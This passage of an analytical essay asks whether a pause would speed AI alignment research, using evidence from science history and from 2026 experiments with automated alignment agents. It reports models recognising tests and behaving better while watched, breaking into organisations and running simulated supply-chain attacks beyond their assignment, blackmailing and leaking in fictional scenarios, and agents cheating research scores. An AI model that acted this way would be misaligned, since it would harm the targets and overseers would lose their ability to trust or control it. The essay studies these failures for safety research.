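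Some of that improvement may not be real. After the training, o3 remarked more often that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers also found that when they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for "this is a test", it misbehaved more in some scenarios. A falling rate of bad behaviour may therefore partly reflect models getting better at recognising tests. That becomes more likely as models become more capable, so these measures may be least reliable for the models whose safety matters most.

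The news in 2026 was worse, and the Hugging Face attack was not the only incident. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a simulation in which models could attack targets outside their assignment (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters turned off, GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

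Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Capability may explain much of the change, so these were not necessarily years of negative progress. To complete an attack, a model has to be both willing and able, and the rate for Sol might have been higher if it had been a better hacker. Wang and colleagues also found that, among 21 older models, those that scored higher on tests of knowledge were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44. Alignment methods may have improved throughout these years but not kept pace with the models' capabilities.

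The shelving can also be seen as a success for the researchers, since OpenAI's tests caught the problem before the public release. But it most clearly shows that, after ten years of work on reward hacking and related problems, the company's methods did not reliably produce a model that kept to its instructions.

### How much of the problem this work has touched

Some researchers think the same record shows a small, young field whose methods already work. They can cite *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Leike summed up a cautious version of this view in the title of a 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*.

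One alignment researcher went further in late 2025 and argued that getting AI to do what its developers intend was "basically happening". He wrote that developers had trained models harder and harder on imperfect rewards and had got better assistants rather than monsters. When models deceived people in tests, he argued, they usually had reason to think their employer wanted them to, and clear instructions almost eliminated the behaviour. He also cited Cundy and Gleave (2025), who trained a model against a lie detector and cut its lies from 25% to 5%. He thought the available tools would probably be enough.

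Readers replied that their models regularly invented quotations and then defended them, and he conceded that one of their examples had shifted his view a little. His best argument was that people could read the models' reasoning and had never found a model scheming to take over the world. That is still a fair point about takeover. But hundreds of agents have since joined in an attack that nobody had asked for, so his broader claim that models mostly do what developers intend now looks weaker.

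Soares holds the opposite view. In the review of proposals mentioned above, he wrote that the field was basically not working on the hard part of the problem, and he and Yudkowsky made a similar case to the general public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks the hard part comes when an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to situations far from its training but its good behaviour does not. The analogy is to evolution, which shaped humans to have children, yet humans invented birth control once they were clever enough.

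Soares also proposed something that could serve as a yardstick. Suppose that someone could build a highly capable AI that reliably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This would be a terrible thing to build, but knowing how would be an enormous advance, because it would mean that people could point such a system at any one thing of their choosing. He thought that nobody had any idea how to do it. By this measure the first years of alignment research had produced almost nothing, however much better chatbots had become. (He added that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals he criticised.)

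Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, accepts much of what both sides say about the evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that present models are mostly well aligned, but that the field has not yet met the difficulties he expects from systems whose work people can't check. This seems the most defensible position. The successes are real, but they involve models that humans can still supervise. They could amount to half of the job or a hundredth, depending on how different later models turn out to be, and we can't determine that from any result so far.

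### Years, people and models rose together

Even if everyone agreed on how much progress there had been, its cause would be hard to identify. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled and the best models became far more capable. Either change, or the three years of extra time, could explain the improvements in the system cards. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than four months after o3, so the passing of time explains little of the drop in measured deception between the two models. The drop could have come from a new training method, a larger team or a more capable model that understood its instructions better.

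Comparing the four lines of work doesn't solve this, because they differ in more than their inputs. Robustness had many papers and slow progress, while interpretability had fewer people and moved faster. This might mean that extra people help little, or that robustness is the harder problem. MIRI had time but few people and didn't succeed, but it also chose some of the hardest questions.

A halt would give the field more years and perhaps more people without more capable models, a combination it has never had. Researchers could imitate part of this by training copies of an old model with the best methods of 2020, 2023 and 2026. If the copies trained with later methods behaved much better, the improvement would have come from what people had learned, since the underlying model was the same. Ouyang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-3 was a small experiment of this kind, and its result was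 encouraging. But it couldn't show whether OpenAI had needed those years to find the method or could have found it sooner with more people.

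## How time, money and people have traded off in other sciences

Alignment research has only one history, in which years, staff and models all grew together, whereas other sciences have hundreds of fields of very different sizes to compare. They also include research whose outcome we now know, such as the atomic bomb and the search for a cure for cancer. Several claims about alignment are claims about research in general, so we can test them against this older evidence.

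### Whether larger fields change their ideas faster

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analyzed about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations among them. They counted a paper as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing the older papers it built on. They estimate that the share of disruptive papers falls steeply as a field publishes more. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

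| Papers in the field per year | Share that are disruptive | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Number of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column is less discouraging than the others, because a field with a hundred times as many papers still produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If papers stand in for researchers, and highly disruptive papers for conceptual progress, the parallelization exponent is about 0.6 for the first tenfold growth and 0.2 for the second. Both substitutions are crude, but the results suggest that growth helps a small field a good deal and a very large one only a little. Alignment, with several hundred technical researchers, is probably near the small end.

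Chu and Evans suggest two reasons for the slowdown. Readers with too many papers to read turn to the famous ones they already know, and new ideas that arrive together compete for attention, so none of them spreads. The ranking of a field's fifty most cited papers correlates with the next year's ranking at 0.25 when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and at 0.74 when it publishes 100,000.

Small fields take a long time to adopt new ideas too. Among papers from 1980 in a field of 1,000 papers a year, those that eventually joined the most cited 0.1% took a median of nine years to get there. A ten-year halt would leave room for about one round of this. (Researchers can of course use an idea long before it becomes famous, and papers now circulate faster than they did in 1980.)

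Field size may not be the cause because, as Chu and Evans acknowledge, a young field might try many directions, settle on a productive one and then grow because of it. Size still mattered when they allowed for the passage of time, but they could not rule out every other explanation. Citations can also give a misleading picture of progress. A paper describing a method for measuring small quantities of protein has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982, even though the field has advanced since then.

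Spending more on research can sustain progress even when the return to research is falling. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the rate of progress in several industries with the research effort behind it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year, and chipmakers kept up the pace by hiring more researchers.

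If alignment research became harder at the same rate as chip research, a field growing by 21% a year would still progress about 13% faster each year. But chipmakers could measure their progress by counting transistors. They also mostly improved an existing kind of device, so their record is much better evidence about refining a known idea than about finding a new one.

### Whether a generation has to pass

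Soares's expectation of 25-year pieces of work draws on Planck's remark that new truths win when their opponents die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by examining what happened after leading scientists died early.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" starts from 12,935 elite life scientists, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. It matches 3,076 narrow subfields in which these 452 had recently published with 31,142 similar subfields whose elite scientist had survived. It then compares how the two groups changed after the death, which removes any trend that affected both.

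After a star scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output hardly changed, but the number of newcomers' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter fell slightly.

Planck was partly right, since outsiders stayed away while the star was alive and brought in newer ideas after the star died. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and only three were journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging someone so eminent was enough to put outsiders off.

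The study gives much less support to the idea that a field has to wait for a new generation. Most of the newcomers were already scientists in other subfields. They worked on the subfield's usual questions and did not overturn its accepted views. They also published no more in total than before, so other subfields lost the papers that this one gained. Soares has in mind something closer to a real scientific revolution. Azoulay and colleagues cite three studies of such changes, published between 1978 and 1995, which found little evidence that established scientists accept them more slowly than beginners do.

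Soares could fairly reply that this evidence doesn't address his bigger worry, which is that only people who grew up with a half-finished framework may be able to finish it. He is less worried about old researchers blocking a new framework. We can learn little from how readily people accept a theory about who could have invented it. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, and theoretical alignment work is more like pure mathematics than biomedicine.

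So his 25-year figure hasn't been refuted, but there is one less reason to believe it. Where eminent people do hold a field back, a funder may not need to wait for them to retire. It could pay outsiders to enter the field, which takes money and perhaps a few years. This might not help alignment, though. Azoulay and colleagues point out that some gatekeeping may be useful in a new field, where people need shared assumptions before they can build on each other's work.

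### How long hard problems stay open

Mathematical conjectures allow a simpler test, because mathematicians nearly always agree on whether someone has proved one. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group, collected conjectures from Wikipedia with the dates they were posed and resolved, and it updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* also includes unsolved conjectures, counting each for as long as it has been open. The data closely fit a constant chance of solution of about 0.6% a year, which leaves half of all conjectures still open after 117 years.

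Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, could not reject a model in which open conjectures are proved at a constant rate of 1% a year. They doubted that such a rate can be estimated reliably, because there are few data and the growing number of mathematicians hides the true pattern.

If the chance is constant, a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be proved in the next ten years as one posed last week. The table shows how much extra years would help if alignment depended on solving problems like these. The last two rows use the 0.6% rate and assume that the problems are independent.

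| What has to be solved | Chance in 10 extra years | Chance in 30 extra years |
|---|---|---|
| One problem, at 0.6% a year | 6% | 16% |
| One problem, at 1% a year | 10% | 26% |
| Any one of ten problems | 45% | 83% |
| All of three problems | 0.02% | 0.4% |

A ten-year halt would be very valuable in the third case and nearly useless in the last. The number of separate routes to a solution matters more here than whether the halt lasts ten years or thirty.

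If every proof needed the same long chain of steps, we would not expect a constant rate either. With four steps in a row, averaging 42 years each, mathematicians would prove only about one conjecture in 9,000 within ten years of posing it, compared with one in 17 at the constant rate. Mathematicians do prove some conjectures quickly. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures including one from 1963 that took eight years to prove and one from 1890 that took 78. But this is weak evidence against long chains, since a mixture of easy problems and problems with very long chains could also look like a constant rate.

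The 117-year figure could be too low or too high. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which makes the waits look too short, but they also remember especially hard ones, which makes the waits look too long. The waits also include any years when nobody was working on the problem.

That last effect may be large, judging by what has happened to the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began listing them on a website in 2023. From January 2024 to August 2025, before AI models began solving them, 111 changed from open to solved. Some turned out to have old, forgotten solutions. Others may only have needed somebody to try them, which more people could do without any extra years.

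### Proofs made with AI

The seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offer a rough check on the old rate of 0.6% a year per problem. At that rate, mathematicians should have solved about one of the seven in 26 years, and they have solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had worked on it for about six weeks with an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model. As recently as August, Howlett (2026) had reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis.

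The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published a few days later, said that no outsider had yet reported checking that the code stated the right problem. But Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that the two organisations did check this, and that a mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated their checks and found no errors.

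Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper on a second Millennium problem, about the equations that describe how fluids flow. That result is less secure, because the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released. If both proofs hold, the old rate looks badly out of date, since it implies only about a one in 1,900 chance that two of the six remaining problems would be solved in the same year. If only the Riemann proof holds, the timing could be luck, since the old rate implies a 3.5% chance that one of the six would be solved in any given year.

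Other results from 2026 suggest that the rate has risen for some problems. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a well-known conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars each (The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*).

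Announcements overstate the change, though, because companies publicise successes and rarely mention failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided this by giving five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems, which Thomas Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none. If the old 0.6% rate applied to these problems, 3% would be worth about five years of human effort, which is a lot for $300 a problem. But a second attempt with the same model might add very little, and nearly all of the problems are still open.

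The successes also seem to depend on ideas people already had. Alpöge started from a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). Problems that require extensive new theory are still beyond AlphaProof Nexus, according to a Russian news report, *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). It is too early to say whether the Riemann proof also contains new theory, because Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all of it.

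For any part of alignment that researchers can state as a theorem, 0.6% a year is therefore probably too low, and a halt that left existing models in use would keep the benefit. The hard part is stating the theorem. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the stated claim, but people have to decide whether it is the claim they care about. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but nobody has written a mathematical statement that alignment researchers would accept as their problem.

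### A bomb and a cure

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium. Within months, physicists in several countries realised that this might allow a chain reaction. In 1942 the US Army took charge of building a bomb, and its Manhattan Project tested one in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak.

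Much of the project's money went on building plants for several methods of making bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would work best. The project also had the resources to recover from a serious mistake. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos learned that their design for a plutonium bomb would not work, so they reorganised the laboratory around a different design and tested it about a year later.

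Germany is a rough comparison. Its physicists had the same published discoveries to work from but far less money, and they had not built a working reactor by the end of the war. Money clearly mattered, but at a late stage. Physicists had discovered the atomic nucleus in 1911 and the neutron in 1932. If a government had offered $2 billion and 125,000 people for an atomic bomb in 1930, nobody would have known what to build.

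In January 1971, President Nixon called for a concentrated effort against cancer, with the atomic bomb and the Moon landings in mind. He signed the National Cancer Act that December, and the National Cancer Institute's budget rose from $233 million in 1971 to $815 million in 1977. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976. The cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman objected that the effort was like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's law of gravity.

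Spiegelman was largely right. Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues did not show until 1976 that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in the bird's own cells. In 1982, researchers found the first mutated cancer gene in a human tumour. Trastuzumab and imatinib, two of the first drugs aimed at the products of such genes, reached the American market in 1998 and 2001. Age-adjusted death rates from cancer in the United States kept rising until 1991, then fell by about a third over the next three decades, partly because fewer people smoked. A ten-year deadline set in 1971 would have passed just before the 1982 discovery.

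But the money did achieve a lot. It helped pay for the basic biology that the later drugs depended on, and some cures came without that biology. In the mid-1970s doctors learned to use a combination of drugs that included cisplatin to cure most cases of advanced testicular cancer, which had usually been fatal. A biophysicist had discovered cisplatin's effect on cells by accident during an experiment with bacteria.

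Vaccines have also taken very different amounts of time to develop. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped that an HIV vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years, but forty years later researchers still had none that worked well enough to license. The United States authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Governments spent billions of dollars to speed up development, but researchers had already spent years working on messenger-RNA vaccines and on the spike protein of related viruses.

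### Doubling a budget

None of these programmes shows the effect of spreading money across a whole science. Congress came close to testing this when it doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Adjusted for the rising cost of research, the increase was about two-thirds.

Universities responded by building laboratories and hiring researchers, who then applied for their own grants. When the NIH budget stopped growing, the success rate of applications fell from about 30% to about 20% within a few years. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), concluded that steadier growth would have been better, and that young researchers suffered most from the sudden stop. Funding for AI safety has recently grown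 faster than the NIH budget did, so a sudden stop could cause the same problems in alignment.

It is harder to estimate how many discoveries the doubling produced, but two studies of NIH funding in general give some idea. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011) compared applicants who narrowly won a standard grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra paper over five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason is that many of the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere, so the result doesn't mean that the research would have happened without funding.

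In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and two other economists found that each extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. But patents and papers are poor measures of whether anyone understood a disease better, and that understanding was what was missing in 1971.

### Which kind of problem alignment is

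A crash programme works when the central ideas already exist and the remaining work is mainly testing, building and combining things, because people can do much of that in parallel. When the ideas are missing, money still buys useful research, but nobody can predict when the result will come. The bomb, the two vaccines and most of the cancer programme fit this rule.

The rule doesn't deserve much weight, because it rests on a few famous cases that aren't a representative sample. People remember the Manhattan Project because it succeeded and the war on cancer because its early promises failed. Less famous cases don't always fit the rule. The United States spent about fifteen years and $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft, at a time when engineers could build both reactors and aircraft, and cancelled the project in 1961 before a reactor had powered a flight. The cure for testicular cancer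 is an exception in the other direction.

It is also much easier to see afterwards whether the ideas existed. Niels Bohr, who had helped to explain fission, doubted in 1939 that anyone could make a practical bomb. Many backers of the cancer programme believed they had the central idea, since viruses were known to cause cancer in animals and they expected to find the same in humans. A fair test would take a complete list of large research programmes and ask experts to judge how much people knew at the start of each, using only documents written then. Without such a test, the rule is a reasonable guess based on a few cases.

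If the rule holds, the value of a halt depends on which kind of problem alignment is. If Leike is right that it increasingly looks solvable, it is closer to the atomic bomb project, and more staff and computing power might do much of what a halt would. Soares and MIRI think that the central ideas are missing. If they are right, alignment is closer to cancer research in 1971, and a crash programme would disappoint, but so might a halt of only ten years. Christiano divides the problem into one conceptual difficulty and two that suit experiments, which puts it somewhere in between.

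One way to make this dispute more concrete is to use Spiegelman's comparison and ask what alignment's equivalent of Newton's law would be. Physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed before anyone had purified enough to make one. Nobody can yet calculate whether a training method that keeps today's models honest will still work on a much more capable one, which seems a good reason to think Soares is right about the missing ideas. The doctors who cured testicular cancer couldn't make such a calculation either, but they could see which patients survived.

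## Experiments on replacing years with machine labour

Good researchers are slow to train and hard to find, which is one reason extra money can't easily replace extra time. Automated alignment researchers might change that. These are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human help. Anyone with enough chips can run thousands of copies, so if the agents do good work, a decade of research at today's pace might take only a year. Several groups tested such agents in 2026.

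### Ten failures that a program can score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten known kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and falling for jailbreaks. The study was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. For each kind of behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model of two to seven billion parameters.

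An agent first read a survey of earlier methods. It chose one to try, wrote a short paper explaining it, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It then posted its findings on a forum that the other four agents could read, and started again. A team worked for up to 48 hours, or until its scores stopped rising.

Each benchmark measures the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes. A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed three-quarters of its gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 43%, and a method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged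 the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary. They also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Between them they proposed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average it took them 6.4 hours to get there. On deception, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents closed 85%. (The best human idea did much better than the average one, and the agents beat it by only about 20%.)

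Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted a proposal and never saw its result, while the agents tried about 150 methods and learned from each score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, but some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction after a first run.

Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores typically varied by three points through luck, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. The volunteers may not have been the strongest researchers available. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

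An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training chip, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day.

Thirty runs that began from a human proposal did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This doesn't show that human ideas were unnecessary, because every agent had already read a survey of methods that people had published. The agents were very good at refining existing ideas, and on sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique.

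In a final test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This test is closer to what people would want from an automated researcher, because the model being aligned was more capable than the one aligning it. But Sonnet 5 was working towards the same automated audit that supplied the final score, while Anthropic's training had to do many other things.

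### Supervising a stronger model

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with very little human help. A month later, Anthropic published a more ambitious experiment on a problem that resembles supervising a superintelligence. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher has to find a training method that brings out the stronger model's full ability despite the teacher's mistakes. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

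*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two researchers scored 0.23 after spending seven days adjusting known methods, while nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days. The agents worked about 800 hours in total, roughly seven times as many as two people working eight-hour days over seven days, and cost $18,000.

The best method carried over only partly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second-best method made programming performance worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with its ordinary training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. This was a single quick attempt, but it suggests that the agents had partly fitted their methods to the quirks of two small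 models and one dataset.

Anthropic also stresses that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it has a single objective score.

### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that no program can score. The agents were given the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, so they couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The other, which was closer to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them.

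Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented chips for its experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Neither engineering nor the agents' first ideas were the problem. The agents repaired their own computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas resembled the researchers' own early approaches.

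The agents responded badly when those ideas ran into problems, dropping them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and never properly returning to them. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper claiming that the signals it had been asked to find did not exist. Its human reviewer called that inference "a huge leap".

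The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent spent half of its model-use budget, and Kirgis and colleagues think that more time would have produced longer papers with the same weaknesses. If so, the agents lacked judgement, and running them for longer or in larger numbers would not have helped much.

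Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Several members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. But the team published most of the material so that others could check the verdict. When they repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, it found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

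Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents in both this experiment and the August one, so the underlying model can't explain the different results. The most obvious explanation is that the August agents received a reliable score every hour or two, while these agents had to decide for themselves whether an approach was worth continuing.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a later study of agents that create benchmarks, fits this explanation. It found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with the ideas. Agents can apparently manage without human ideas once a benchmark exists, but they still need people to help decide what it should measure.

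### Why judgement is hard to automate

The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* separates crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. On a fuzzy task, reasonable experts may disagree about whether the answer is right. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that humans misjudge in a consistent direction, because an agent that learns from human approval will learn the same error.

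Alignment research has many of these tasks. Since researchers can't safely test for a takeover, they have to measure something else, such as honesty in tests, and judge how strong that evidence is. They also have to combine many results into one verdict. Suppose five studies all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about one in 3,000. That chance rises to one in five if the studies share an assumption and are wrong only when it is wrong. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training.

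Other sciences usually recover from mistakes like this because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and the mistake did little harm. In alignment, the first clear sign of a mistake might be a misaligned system that people have already released.

The agents might also be hostile, though none of this requires it. Under the usual plan, each generation of AI helps align the next, so an early generation that secretly has other aims could pass on a flawed method and a convincing argument for it. People would then be relying on the agents' own work to establish whether the agents can be trusted.

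Current agents also sometimes cheat in their research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from a cheating attempt. The rate is low, but the monitor that looked for cheating ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it might share their blind spots. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents were not good enough at locating such hacks. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, which is a concern for any plan that depends on large numbers of agents.

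### Whether checking is easier than producing

The standard reply is that people only need to be able to recognise good research, not do it themselves. Leike and two colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it.

For some work this is clearly right. Software checked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis much faster than he had found it, and breaking a defence against adversarial inputs has evidently been easier than inventing one that holds. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment likewise found faults that the agents writing the papers had not avoided. (Both papers were bad, though, so nobody knows whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.)

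The same examples show where the reply is weaker. Conferences had accepted some of the broken defences, so ordinary reviewers had missed flaws that a few specialists could find. Those specialists could also settle the question by carrying out an attack, but nobody could do that for a claim about how a superintelligence will behave when it is free to act. Checking work seems to be easier than producing it when a critic can demonstrate the mistakes, which may not be possible for much of the hardest alignment work.

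Even where checking is easier, someone still has to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief had told them to double their output with AI, which they nearly did after ten months. Total code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

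| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company kept up mainly by letting machines do more of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses gradual damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. A software company can accept that risk because it can usually fix faults later.

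Checking could limit how much agents speed up alignment research, as Amdahl's law describes. Suppose a group spends 80% of its time producing results and 20% checking them. If agents did all of the production instantly, the group could spend all its time checking and would get through five times as many results a year. If the agents' work took twice as long to check, the group would get through only two and a half times as many.

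Ten qualified people can check ten results at once, so this limit isn't purely serial. It becomes serial when the next experiment has to wait for the verdict on the last one. In either case, the scarce input is the attention of people who can judge the work, and a halt would provide more of it. If agents make everything else easy, an extra year of human judgement could be worth more than it is now.

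AI reviewers could take over part of the checking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two humans. A third or fourth AI reviewer therefore adds fewer new criticisms.

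The AAAI conference, a large annual AI meeting, tested AI reviews on its 2026 submissions. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 54% of responding authors and reviewers found the AI reviews useful, but 49% said the reviews missed points that a human would probably have caught. Such reviews can make human experts more productive but can't yet replace them.

### Which research speeds up first

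One forecaster tried to predict which areas of AI research will first go ten times faster. They rated ten areas on seven factors, including how easily researchers can tell whether an idea worked, how much the work depends on new insight, and whether labour or computing power limits it. The scores below combine the forecaster's ratings with those of three AI models. A higher score means AI should speed the area up sooner.

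| Research area | Aim | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that turns models into agents | capabilities | 7.4 |
| Cheaper training and running of models | capabilities | 7.1 |
| Producing and selecting training data | capabilities | 6.2 |
| Training methods for finished models | capabilities | 6.2 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | safety | 5.9 |
| Limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | safety | 5.8 |
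| Interpretability | safety | 5.5 |
| Better algorithms for initial training | capabilities | 5.4 |
| Supervising work that people can't easily check | safety | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | safety | 4.0 |

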